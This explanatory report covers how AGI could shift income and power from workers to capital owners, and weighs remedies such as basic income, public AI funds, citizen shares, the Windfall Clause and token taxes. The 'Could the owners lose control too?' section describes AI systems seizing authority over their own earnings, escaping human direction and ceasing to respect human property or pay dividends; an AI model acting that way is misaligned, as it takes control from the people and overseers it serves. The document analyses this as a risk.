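Countries with valuable natural resources might do better. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even so, 5 per cent of world income would be a large sum for the very poorest countries, which together produce less than 1 per cent of the world's output today, but they would find it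 difficult to own the resources and keep the proceeds.

If a country buys its AI and robots from abroad, its output could grow while most of the profits leave. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality at home might even fall, because the people with the largest incomes would live elsewhere. An official who looked only at inequality within the country might think things were going well.

### What the labour market shows so far

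Labour-market data show no sign of mass displacement as of late 2026. In September 2026, Growiec and colleagues still described AI's economic effects as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, probably because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

Studies of AI's effects on jobs and pay in particular places and periods give mixed results. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Ruan reviews several published in 2025. Stefania Albanesi and colleagues found that, before today's chatbots arrived, European employment had grown in occupations exposed to AI, mainly skilled ones. Alessandra Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that adopting AI had reduced employment in American local labour markets. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that workers took up chatbots quickly, with little effect on their pay or hours in the first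 years. Ruan concludes that the effects depend on the institutions, the tasks and the length of time considered.

These results count against the idea that AI has already made large numbers of people unemployable. They are much weaker evidence about what full automation would do. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so one would expect a healthy labour market in the early years whether or not a collapse followed.

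Unemployment figures might also not reveal the problem. In the economy of 100 people, everyone keeps a job, but those without capital still lose half their income. The labour share is a better warning sign, and there is some evidence that AI is already reducing it. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Antonio Minniti and colleagues, which found that AI development lowers the labour share in European regions.

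The cost of automation may delay these changes. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which estimated that, in jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That study looked at specialised systems, however, and a general model can spread its development costs over thousands of tasks. The price of a given level of ability in language models has also fallen by much more than half each year, so an estimate of decades seems too long for office work, though perhaps not for bricklaying.

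### Why people could lose power as well as income

Some countries with a lot of oil have wealthy governments and poor, badly educated citizens. Political scientists call this the resource curse. A ruler who can pay for everything with oil money doesn't need to tax people, and so has less reason to educate them or give them a vote. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AGI could put every government and large company in this position, because they would no longer profit from investing in people if machines produced the wealth.

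The comparison doesn't prove that this will happen. Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is, and Norway, which was already a democracy with good schools when it found oil, remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from, but that offers little reassurance to people in countries without such institutions. AGI could also make governments less dependent on human workers than oil does, since even the richest oil states still need doctors, engineers and soldiers.

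*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human needs, partly because they can't run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, the pressure to serve people weakens.

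Each step in handing government work to AI could be sensible. A ministry might let AI process planning applications because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Later, it might let AI draft the planning rules because no official can keep up with the applications. The companies affected might use AI to lobby over the rules, and residents who object might find that nobody at the ministry can explain them. Meanwhile, the government would depend increasingly on taxes from those companies rather than from residents.

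*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that powerful people will do well and lose interest in everyone else, while *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the powerful may lose control too.

People's work has also protected them more directly, because governments have relied on police and soldiers who could refuse to shoot protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers there did not stop them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with robot soldiers would not have to worry that they might refuse to shoot.

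### How a bad outcome could become permanent

People have recovered from terrible inequality before. Wars and revolutions destroyed some great fortunes, careless heirs wasted others, and workers organised and won the vote. *Lock-in* means that the people who lose from a distribution of wealth or power can no longer change it. Lock-in would turn a fall in the labour share from a serious economic problem into a catastrophe, because it would affect everyone born afterwards as well as the people who lost their jobs.

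Automation could remove several of the ways inequality has been reduced in the past. Trammell and Patel note that robot armies would make revolts easier to put down. Family trusts already let the dead restrict how their heirs spend, and AI could enforce such restrictions for centuries. Families that did waste their money would stay poor, because nobody could earn a new fortune by working. If people lived much longer, some fortunes might never change hands.

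The end of the need for human labour could be a catastrophe even if nobody starved. If the owners of AGI paid everyone else a comfortable allowance but could stop it at will, most of humanity would live permanently under their domination.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to estimate such risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated only the risks they knew about.

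One of the 24 risks was *power centralisation*, in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or have access to it. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 11 per cent. When the experts named the three risks that worried them most, power centralisation was the second most common choice, after weapons and cyberattacks.

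The 18 per cent covers every outcome that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic, for example one that killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or led to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". It is therefore not an estimate of the chance of permanent lock-in. The financial threshold is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a financial crash caused by the failure of one dominant AI company could meet it, and the world would recover.

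The panel may also have been unusually worried. People who study AI risks are more likely to answer a survey about them, and earlier research found that subject experts give much higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, so its answers are weak evidence of how people in the Global South see the danger. The estimates are still useful for comparing risks. The drop from 18 to 11 per cent suggests that these experts think ordinary policies would help but leave more than half of the risk in place. Several thought this was because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it and can use the profits to stay ahead.

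### Can votes and rights survive without economic power?

Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality if governments do nothing, but they are more hopeful about democracy. Although they know the argument that workers won the vote because industrial economies depended on them, they don't think political power must always come from work. Most pensioners no longer work, for example, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

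Redistribution might become easier in some ways. Today, high taxes can discourage people from working hard or starting businesses, but that would no longer be a reason to avoid them if machines did the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they may be more willing to tax it.

Pensioners no longer work, but they live among people whose work is still needed, including their own children. Human officials send out the payments, human judges decide disputes, and human police enforce the judgments. A president who wanted to stop paying pensions would need thousands of people to cooperate. If AI did all of these jobs, the right to a pension would depend on what instructions those systems followed and who could change them.

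Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to cause destruction could be another source of power. AI might let many people make something like a dangerous virus, and the rich would then have to take their demands seriously. This would be a grim foundation for democracy, because the rich would have strong reason to watch everyone closely and restrict what they could do, and with enough AI they might succeed. Trammell and Patel raise the possibility mainly to show that "real power" could take forms other than work, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default.

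People can probably keep their votes and rights after their labour is no longer needed if institutions already enforce those rights against the rich, but winning them afterwards is much harder. Norwegians would enter an automated economy with working courts and elections, whereas people living under a dictatorship would have neither. They would also no longer be able to use strikes and mutinies, which have brought down dictators in the past. People who want stronger protections therefore have good reason to seek them while others still need their work.

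### Could the owners lose control too?

So far the owners of AI have been the winners, but they may not keep control of it. Growiec and colleagues describe a *dual economy* in which AI systems manage their own earnings and spend them on more chips and robots. The systems might seize this authority, or companies might grant it. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets its AI act alone, so competition could push even cautious firms to give up control.

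If the AI systems respected human property, people would keep what they already had and go on trading among themselves, but the AI economy would grow much faster and eventually hold nearly all wealth. Inequality among people might rise at first and then fall, because the enormous new fortunes would no longer belong to people. In a worse scenario, the two economies would compete for land, energy and minerals, and the AI systems would stop respecting human property.

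This could happen only if developers failed to keep AI systems under human direction, or chose not to. It is more speculative than the prediction that wages will fall, which requires only that machines become cheap and capable. Yet shareholders in large companies already own businesses they hardly control, and rely on laws and human directors to look after their interests. If AI ran the companies and no one could overrule it, dividing the shares equally among all 8 billion people would not protect them, because the AI could stop paying dividends.

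## Can a country share the gains among its own people?

Suppose again that AI triples the output of an economy of 100 people but cuts the labour share to 10 per cent. Someone with no capital sees her income fall from 0.60 to 0.30. Paying everybody an extra 0.30 would make up her loss and cost 30 units, about 11 per cent of the 270 that now goes to owners of capital. The government could provide this extra income by taxing the owners and sending everyone cash, by taking over a ninth of the capital and paying out the earnings, or by giving that ninth to citizens in equal shares.

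The methods differ in how easily someone could later stop paying her. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) order the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital as well as the income from it.

| Scheme | What people receive | Their power over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
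| Basic income | Cash from the government | A vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Public fund | Cash or services from a government that owns shares | The same vote, plus the government's votes as a shareholder |
| Shares for every citizen | Dividends on shares of their own | Their own votes as shareholders |
| Shares with "kill switches" | The same dividends | The ability to shut down some machines themselves |

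Trammell and Ho set aside how the government raises the money, but that can determine whether a scheme works at all.

### Basic income and negative income tax

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, rich or poor. A *negative income tax* pays most to people with no other income and less to people who earn more. Suppose it pays $10,000 a year, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned. A cleaner who earns $8,000 gets $6,000, for a total of $14,000, and anyone who earns $20,000 or more gets nothing.

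A basic income of $10,000 combined with a 50 per cent tax on earnings would also leave the cleaner with $14,000, because she would receive $10,000 and pay $4,000 in tax. The negative income tax moves less money, but officials have to know what everyone earns soon enough to help someone who lost her job last week. A market trader like Atieno, whose sales leave no record, would have trouble proving how little she makes, but a basic income would reach her as long as the government knew she existed.

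*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper from Google DeepMind, recommends a negative income tax as the core of a national plan, alongside support for particular industries. It assesses 24 policies on work, welfare and tax in scenarios that range from mild disruption of the job market to an economy that no longer needs labour. The aim is a "least regret" strategy, one that a country won't be sorry it chose, whichever scenario occurs. A negative income tax suits that aim because few people will claim it if AI displaces few workers, and payments will grow without a new law if wages fall everywhere.

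In the paper, several software agents assess the policies, a method called "multi-agent". Agents can put the same questions to 24 policies in every scenario, which would exhaust a human panel. But they have no record of an economy without labour to learn from, because there has never been one. Agents built on similar models also tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent economists. The method can quickly compare arguments about these policies, but it can't test how the policies would work.

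The study comes from Google DeepMind, whose owner, Alphabet, has a financial stake in the recommendation. Alphabet would pay heavily under a tax on capital and could lose half of its AI business under a bill introduced in the US Senate. A negative income tax would leave its ownership of that business unchanged. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and Milton Friedman argued for a negative income tax in 1962, long before any AI company had an interest in the question.

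*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by two of the company's economists, evaluates eleven policies. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its pieces as their authors' own ideas, not Google's official view. The essay considers how each policy would affect people's agency and democratic power, how it would affect their welfare, how well it would last in different futures, and whether a government could carry it out. The first two criteria can conflict. A generous basic income would protect people's welfare, but on Trammell and Ho's scale it would give them little control.

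### Where the money would come from

Governments now raise much of their revenue from wages. In the economy of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage, so a basic income funded by a tax on wages would give each person back what they paid in tax. A 30 per cent tax on capital income would raise 81 units, enough to pay everyone 0.81. The person with no capital would have 1.11, nearly twice what she had before automation. The richest tenth would still average about 15.3, more than four times their old income.

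This assumes that owners keep investing. As Albrecht warned, a tax on capital can hurt workers if it leaves them with fewer machines. The danger is smaller if the tax falls on *rent*, meaning profit beyond what it takes to attract investors. If investors would accept an 8 per cent return on a data centre that earns 30 per cent, the government could take most of the other 22 points and they would still build it. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, and companies still drill there.

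But an oil field can't move, whereas an AI company can register its software in a low-tax country. Rent is also hard to identify in a new industry. A huge profit may be the reward for a gamble that most investors lost, and taxing it away would discourage similar investments.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the best kind of tax to change as automation advances. At first, a tax on consumption may raise most of the revenue. Later, autonomous AGI systems might put a growing share of resources into building more chips and power stations, which a consumption tax would miss. The government would then have to tax the AGI systems directly. Taxing them more now would leave less to invest in their growth, so the right tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

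Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital, because they expect the owners of chips and robots to end up with nearly all income. They also want any basic income to rise with capital income. If output grew by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, a payment fixed in dollars would halve as a share of output about every four years. People living on the payment might be no poorer than before, but they would keep falling further behind the owners.

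*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that, even if no new jobs appear, AI profits could pay for a basic income worth 11 per cent of national output (roughly $10,000 a year for each American) once AI is five to six times as productive as existing automation. If the government took a third of the profits instead of the present 15 per cent, AI would need to be only half that productive. These figures come from a simple model of the economy and are rough at best, but they suggest that a country's tax rate could matter as much as the next improvement in the technology.

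AI companies have begun to propose such taxes themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits and capital gains, possibly including a tax on automated labour. The Decoder reports that the paper also recommends a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week at full pay.

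Amodei would start with better data on lost jobs and incentives for employers to keep their staff. According to Fortune (2026), he would turn to measures such as a basic income if AI reduced the demand for labour more permanently. The money could come from "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. His company, Anthropic, has committed $200 million to a fund that will support trials and evaluations of promising policies. It also proposes a framework for the United States with stages of intervention, each giving workers and the economy time to adapt before the next. The company says the rules must apply to every developer, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

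These documents commit the companies to very little. Both have asked governments to tax their industry, but they won't owe such a tax until a legislature passes it, and they will be free to lobby over the details.

### What Alaska and Norway did with oil money

A government that owns shares can collect income from a company without setting a new tax every year. Alaska and Norway are the usual precedents. Both invest oil money for the public, but they spend the returns differently.

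Alaska created its fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hadn't reduced employment overall, though more people worked part time. A much larger payment might have a different effect.

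Norway's fund invests only abroad, and as a rule the government spends about 3 per cent of its value each year through the ordinary budget. Norwegians receive this money as schools, hospitals and pensions rather than cheques, which Trammell and Ho consider closer to a system of free basic services. An Alaskan can spend her $1,000 dividend as she likes, but it won't cover an operation. A Norwegian can get the operation if the government runs its hospitals well.

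The Alaskan dividend was also less secure than many residents had assumed. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no right to the money unless the legislature voted to pay it. Even when a public fund holds many shares, its supposed owners can therefore still depend on politicians to get paid.

### A public half of the AI companies

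Sanders introduced his bill in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and every existing owner's stake would halve. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate their AI operations from the rest.

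The president would choose seven commissioners from lists submitted by congressional leaders. They would vote the public's shares and appoint company directors, and would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' solvency. Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payment could exceed $1,000 for everyone in America, which matches 5 per cent of $7 trillion divided among about 340 million people.

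It isn't clear how the fund would raise that much cash. The bill bars payments that would require the government to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends or some other source. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that 5 per cent is about ten times what technology companies typically pay out. At the usual rate, the fund would receive about $35 billion a year, or $100 a person. The commissioners could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest, and the public's half would grow more slowly. Cameron also expects the shares to lose value if the government takes half of each company with the stated aim of being able to slow AI down.

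Some objections concern the government's position as an owner. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The American Action Forum worries about competition, because rival companies may begin to act alike if one owner has directors on their boards and gives them all the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but a violation would be difficult to prove.

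DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, which saved revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because it draws on the knowledge of all humanity. This is close to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about the tree of knowledge, and Nozick's objections to that argument apply here too. Also, if everyone's knowledge went into AI, people in Kenya have as good a claim to the gains as Americans, but the bill would pay only Americans.

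Another complaint is that the plan would take from the people it is meant to help. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that issuing new shares could reduce the value of ordinary Americans' retirement savings. It would, but most of the loss would fall on the rich, because they own most of the shares. Someone with $2,000 in AI shares might lose $1,000 once and then receive $1,000 a year, if the fund could pay it. Someone with $2 million in AI shares might lose $1 million.

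Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it. A smaller stake may have better prospects, since the White House was thinking along similar lines, according to Axios. When asked in October 2026 about taking a national share in AI companies, President Trump said, "I might."

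According to Cameron, OpenAI had suggested that it and other large developers each give the government a 5 per cent stake, although the Washington Sun has alleged that Altman privately rejected such a plan. On Sanders's valuation, 5 per cent of the companies would be worth about $700 billion. Even if the fund paid out 5 per cent of that every year, each American would get only about $100 a year.

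### Shares for every citizen

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes giving citizens shares in large companies through an "American Equity Fund". Each year the fund would collect 2.5 per cent of the value of these companies, in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of privately held land, in dollars, and distribute both to every citizen over 18. Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise their profits or move them abroad, and because citizens who owned shares would want the companies to do well.

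He offered the plan as a way to start a conversation. His figure of 2.5 per cent is much smaller than Sanders's 50, but the transfers would add up. If a company handed over 2.5 per cent in new shares every year, its original owners would hold about half of it after 27 years. The slow approach gives investors time to adjust and lets later generations receive shares too, whereas a single distribution would leave out everyone born after it.

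People who receive shares can also sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed the money or doubted that the vouchers would be worth anything. Factory managers and a few well-connected businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho mention that a government could restrict such sales. This would protect a family's income in twenty years, but it would stop a mother from selling her shares this year to pay for an operation.

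A simpler policy would be to give people cash and let those who want shares buy them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons this might not be enough. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages, or because they trust the government to keep paying them. Concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, including those who chose not to buy shares. And a large fund can make investments that small savers can't, such as buying into private companies.

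Owning shares gives people some legal protection that a basic income doesn't. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them, whereas the constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Citizens also keep their shares if the company moves abroad. But courts can protect shareholders only if people obey their rulings. Trammell and Ho consider giving people kill switches for the machines they own, which they could use much as workers use strikes. Shutting down a power station, for example, would put pressure on a government but could also cut power to a hospital. Trammell and Ho mention the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and acknowledge that it could be immensely dangerous.

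### Whether an unjust state can do any of this

All of these remedies except philanthropy rely on a government that can collect the money and is willing to pass it on. Structural critics reply that a society that needs them is unlikely to have such a government. In some countries, the rich already pay for most political campaigning, and they would also owe most of a tax on capital.

Distributing money is sometimes easier for poorer countries than it seems. In 2020 Togo used its voter register and mobile phones to send emergency payments to more than half a million people, many of them informal workers. Collecting the money is harder. Togo can't tax a Californian company's worldwide profits, and donors helped with some of its payments.

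Willingness is the deeper problem, but unfair societies have also built welfare systems. In 1871 the number of votes a person had in Swedish local elections depended on income, and in several dozen places one man had more votes than everybody else combined. Sweden introduced a nearly universal pension in 1913 and later built one of the world's most generous welfare states. Germany began compulsory health insurance in 1883, under a government that had banned socialist organisations and hoped to win workers away from them.

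In both countries, the people who benefited could cause trouble. Swedish workers held a general strike for the vote in 1902, and conservatives finally accepted equal voting rights in 1918, when they feared the revolution in Germany would spread. These cases count against the claim that an unjust state can't share wealth, but they support the critics' view that it rarely does so without pressure. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on the AI companies' proposals, similarly argues that redistribution can't work as a plan the companies volunteer, because social contracts tend to be "extracted from the powerful by the affected".

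Brazil is a more hopeful precedent because strikes mattered less there. It was one of the most unequal countries in the world in 2003, when it launched Bolsa Família, a programme that paid cash to poor families. The programme came to reach about a quarter of the population and cost around half a per cent of national output. Many recipients were informal workers who had no employer to strike against, but they could vote. The low cost also made the programme easier for richer Brazilians to accept, whereas a tax large enough to replace most people's wages would meet far more resistance.

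Unjust societies can also build their injustices into the policies meant to share the gains. The American Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, who made up about two-thirds of Black workers, and Congress didn't cover most of them until the 1950s. A negative income tax that required a bank account and a full record of earnings could exclude many of the poorest people today without mentioning them.

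These cases suggest that a country can share the gains from AI even if it is unjust, but it needs a government that can reach its people, and poor people need some way to put pressure on that government. Many countries currently meet both conditions.

### Acting while people still have leverage

*The Intelligence Curse* warns that full automation could remove much of this pressure, and *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts less redistribution for that reason. Trammell and Ho add that industrial work brought people together in cities and gave employers a reason to want them literate, both of which made it easier for workers to organise.

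Even a little redistribution could give people a lot if the economy grew enough. If output rose a hundredfold, dividing 1 per cent of it equally would give each person as much as an equal share of all of today's output. But people without leverage would have no way to insist on that 1 per cent.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Rich people who cheat on their taxes today face a legal system that other rich people pay for, and each has a reason to keep paying as long as the others would punish a cheat. This arrangement could continue after most people had stopped working, though it could also collapse after a war or a political crisis.

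Waiting for mass unemployment to force governments to act is risky. A crisis might persuade voters to tax AI companies, but it might also bring to power someone who doesn't intend to share the gains. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that fascism rose in the 1930s, when unemployment was widespread.

A second objection to the companies' plans, raised in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, is that it may be too early to legislate, since nobody knows how AGI will change the economy. A law written in 2026 might tax AI software, for example, when most of the profits end up with the owners of chips. One answer is to agree on measures in advance and introduce them as conditions change. Anthropic has sorted its policy ideas this way, according to how severe the disruption turns out to be. But a promise to start payments once wages collapse would have to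 be kept just as workers lost their power to enforce it.

A country could reduce this risk by setting up a fund now and giving it a fixed percentage of AI profits or shares. If AI proved less profitable than expected, the fund would cost the owners little. Norway did something similar with oil. It passed the law creating its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit only in 1996, so its politicians settled the basic rules while the fund was still empty.

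## Can the gains be shared across borders?

Norway's fund pays for Norwegian schools, and Sanders's bill would send money only to Americans. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, the two countries with nearly all the leading AI companies. Governments elsewhere don't own those companies and have no easy way to tax the profits. OpenAI's idea of donating shares to the US government wouldn't help people in those countries either, because the shares would go into a fund that could pay American citizens, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026).

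If everyone has a claim to a share of the gains, some of the benefits have to cross borders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect this to take a mixture of free services, open models, government provision and coordinated global action, but they offer no detailed plan. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possibilities into sharing money, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing what people need to build them, such as chips and training.

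### What a dollar a day would cost

About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another dollar a day would cost about $292 billion a year, not counting the expense of delivering it.

For comparison, Anthropic took in $17 billion in three months, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had net income of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). The non-profit that controls OpenAI has promised $1 billion in grants over a year, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026).

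| Yearly sum | Billions of dollars | As a share of $292 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's net income, at its latest quarterly rate | 261 | 89% |
| Foreign aid from the OECD's donor countries in 2024 | 212 | 73% |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its latest quarterly rate | 68 | 23% |
| The OpenAI Foundation's promised grants | 1 | 0.3% |

Paying a dollar a day would cost more than all the aid rich countries gave in 2024, and they have cut aid since. The OpenAI Foundation's grants would cover the payments for about 30 hours. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic that quarter, because the company made an operating loss.

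The true cost may be lower. The World Bank defines its $3 line by what a dollar buys in the United States, and prices in many poor countries are less than half as high. Giving each person enough to buy what an extra dollar a day would buy in the United States might therefore cost under $150 billion a year. The money can also be delivered in at least some places. The charity GiveDirectly has been sending adults in some Kenyan villages about 75 cents a day by mobile phone since 2018.

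The sum could also look small in a few years. If AI added $20 trillion a year to world output, $292 billion would be about 1.5 per cent of the gain. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a state so rich that a tenth of a per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. A tenth of a per cent of American output is now about $32 billion, so the American economy would have to grow roughly ninefold before that fraction paid for a dollar a day. But a richer country won't necessarily give even that much. The United States has cut its foreign aid sharply since 2025, though it is richer than ever.

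### The Windfall Clause

The best-known windfall proposal relies on companies instead of governments. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of the world's annual economic output, with rates rising in bands, like an income tax.

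| Band of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Portion of that band the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away nothing from the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. Its donations would total $488 billion, more than enough to give 800 million people a dollar a day for a year.

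Only the company has to agree to a windfall clause, so nobody needs to win an election or negotiate a treaty first. Because the money doesn't pass through one country's treasury, it can go wherever people need it most. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but they see this as the clause's main advantage over most existing taxes.

A company might sign because huge profits are unlikely, which keeps the expected cost of the promise low. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the expected cost would be about $650 million in today's terms. That is about 60 per cent more than the biggest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They think American law would allow the promise, because courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time. In 2005, for example, Facebook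 gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5 billion. That would have been absurd pay from a company then worth about $100 million, but nobody knew at the time what the options would be worth.

This reasoning was much stronger in 2019 than it is now. A company that expects to build AGI within a few years can't put the chance of enormous profits at 1 per cent. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, the promise's expected cost is ten times as high, and higher still because the payments would begin sooner.

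The bands would also raise very little at today's profits. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so Nvidia's annual profit of $261 billion would fall in the second band, and the company would owe about $1.4 billion. A single company would have to earn about $2.6 trillion a year, ten times Nvidia's profit, to owe $292 billion.

A bigger weakness is that the bands apply to each company separately. If one company made $6 trillion in profit a year, it would owe about $970 billion. If ten companies split that profit equally, making $600 billion each, they would owe less than $50 billion between them. The clause would raise the most money if one company made nearly all the profit, but that is also when it would be hardest for outsiders to make the company pay.

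O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use accounting tricks or loopholes to avoid paying, and they leave the details of enforcement to later work. A company can also avoid making a profit without any deception, by spending everything it earns on data centres. Even if a contract entitled a woman in Malawi to a share, she would need a lawyer in California to claim it.

No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause. Perhaps the closest equivalent is the fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5 per cent of its shares, if its stockholders approve. The board may, but need not, add another 2 per cent for each successive 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026)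 adds that the company expects about 20 per cent of its shares to go to the public good, including staff donations and other pledges.

Shares are harder to hide than profits, and this promise takes effect before any windfall arrives. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and will decide how to spend the money. It says it may make large gifts to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations." Its main example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and these workers could be in Bangladesh or Ohio.

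### From a fund for humanity to advice for governments

The Windfall Clause left open who would receive the money and pass it on. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* proposed filling that gap with a fund belonging to all of humanity. Everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. Payments would begin with the poorest people and gradually become an income floor for everyone.

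In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova develops the idea as a "global dividend". She was one of the trust's founding researchers, but she thinks the original clause is probably not enough, because companies can move, hide or reinvest their profits. She considers other sources of money. The fund could own shares in AI companies, AI developers could require any big customer that automates much of its workforce to pay in, or governments could tax AI profits and pass some of the money on. She admits that each has problems. For instance, someone would have to buy shares before their price rose and guess correctly which companies would profit.

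Her most encouraging precedent is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which shares its casino profits among its members. Each member receives $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year, and a trust holds children's payments until they grow up. Tribal law protects these payments, whereas Alaska's legislature can cut its dividend in a bad year. But the Eastern Band has a government, courts and a list of its members, and humanity as a whole has none of these. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of who they are, so whoever ran a global dividend would have to find people like Atieno before paying them.

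The trust became a separate organisation and has moved towards advising governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy ideas and offers to help countries write their own plans for economic disruption. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the trust as a "policy accelerator". Advising governments may well be a better use of a small staff than designing a fund that has no money. But national plans bring back the original difficulty, because a country like Malawi would still have no AI profits to distribute, however carefully it planned. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* also promises support for new ways of sharing the gains broadly, so more designs will probably follow.

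### Taxing AI where people use it

Countries without AI companies could still tax what their residents spend on AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on the tokens a model processes, collected by the government of the country where the customer lives. If a Kenyan customer's bill came to $1 and the tax were 10 per cent, the company would pay Kenya 10 cents, even if the model ran in Ireland. The company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centre to a tax haven, because the tax depends on the customer's location.

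Only the Kenyan government has to agree, and it can make companies comply by threatening to keep them out of its market. The hard part is checking the token count, because a company could under-report its tokens, especially the hidden ones a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider running the model keep an independent record. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings.

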